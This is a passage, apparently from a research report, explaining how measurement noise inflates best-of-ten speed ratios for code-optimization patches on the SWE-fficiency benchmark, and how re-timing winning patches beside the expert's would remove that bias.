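The second figure is probably too high, because noise inflates the best of ten measurements, as it does eff@k. If all ten patches for a task truly reach 97% of the expert's speed, and the measured ratio has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3%, at least one patch will appear to match the expert about 82% of the time. The size of this effect depends on how many patches are close to the expert's speed. Such near ties are common, since 27 of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks that remained unsolved had a best patch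 at 90% to 100% of that speed. Timing each winning patch again next to the expert's, and counting only the new measurements, would remove the bias.
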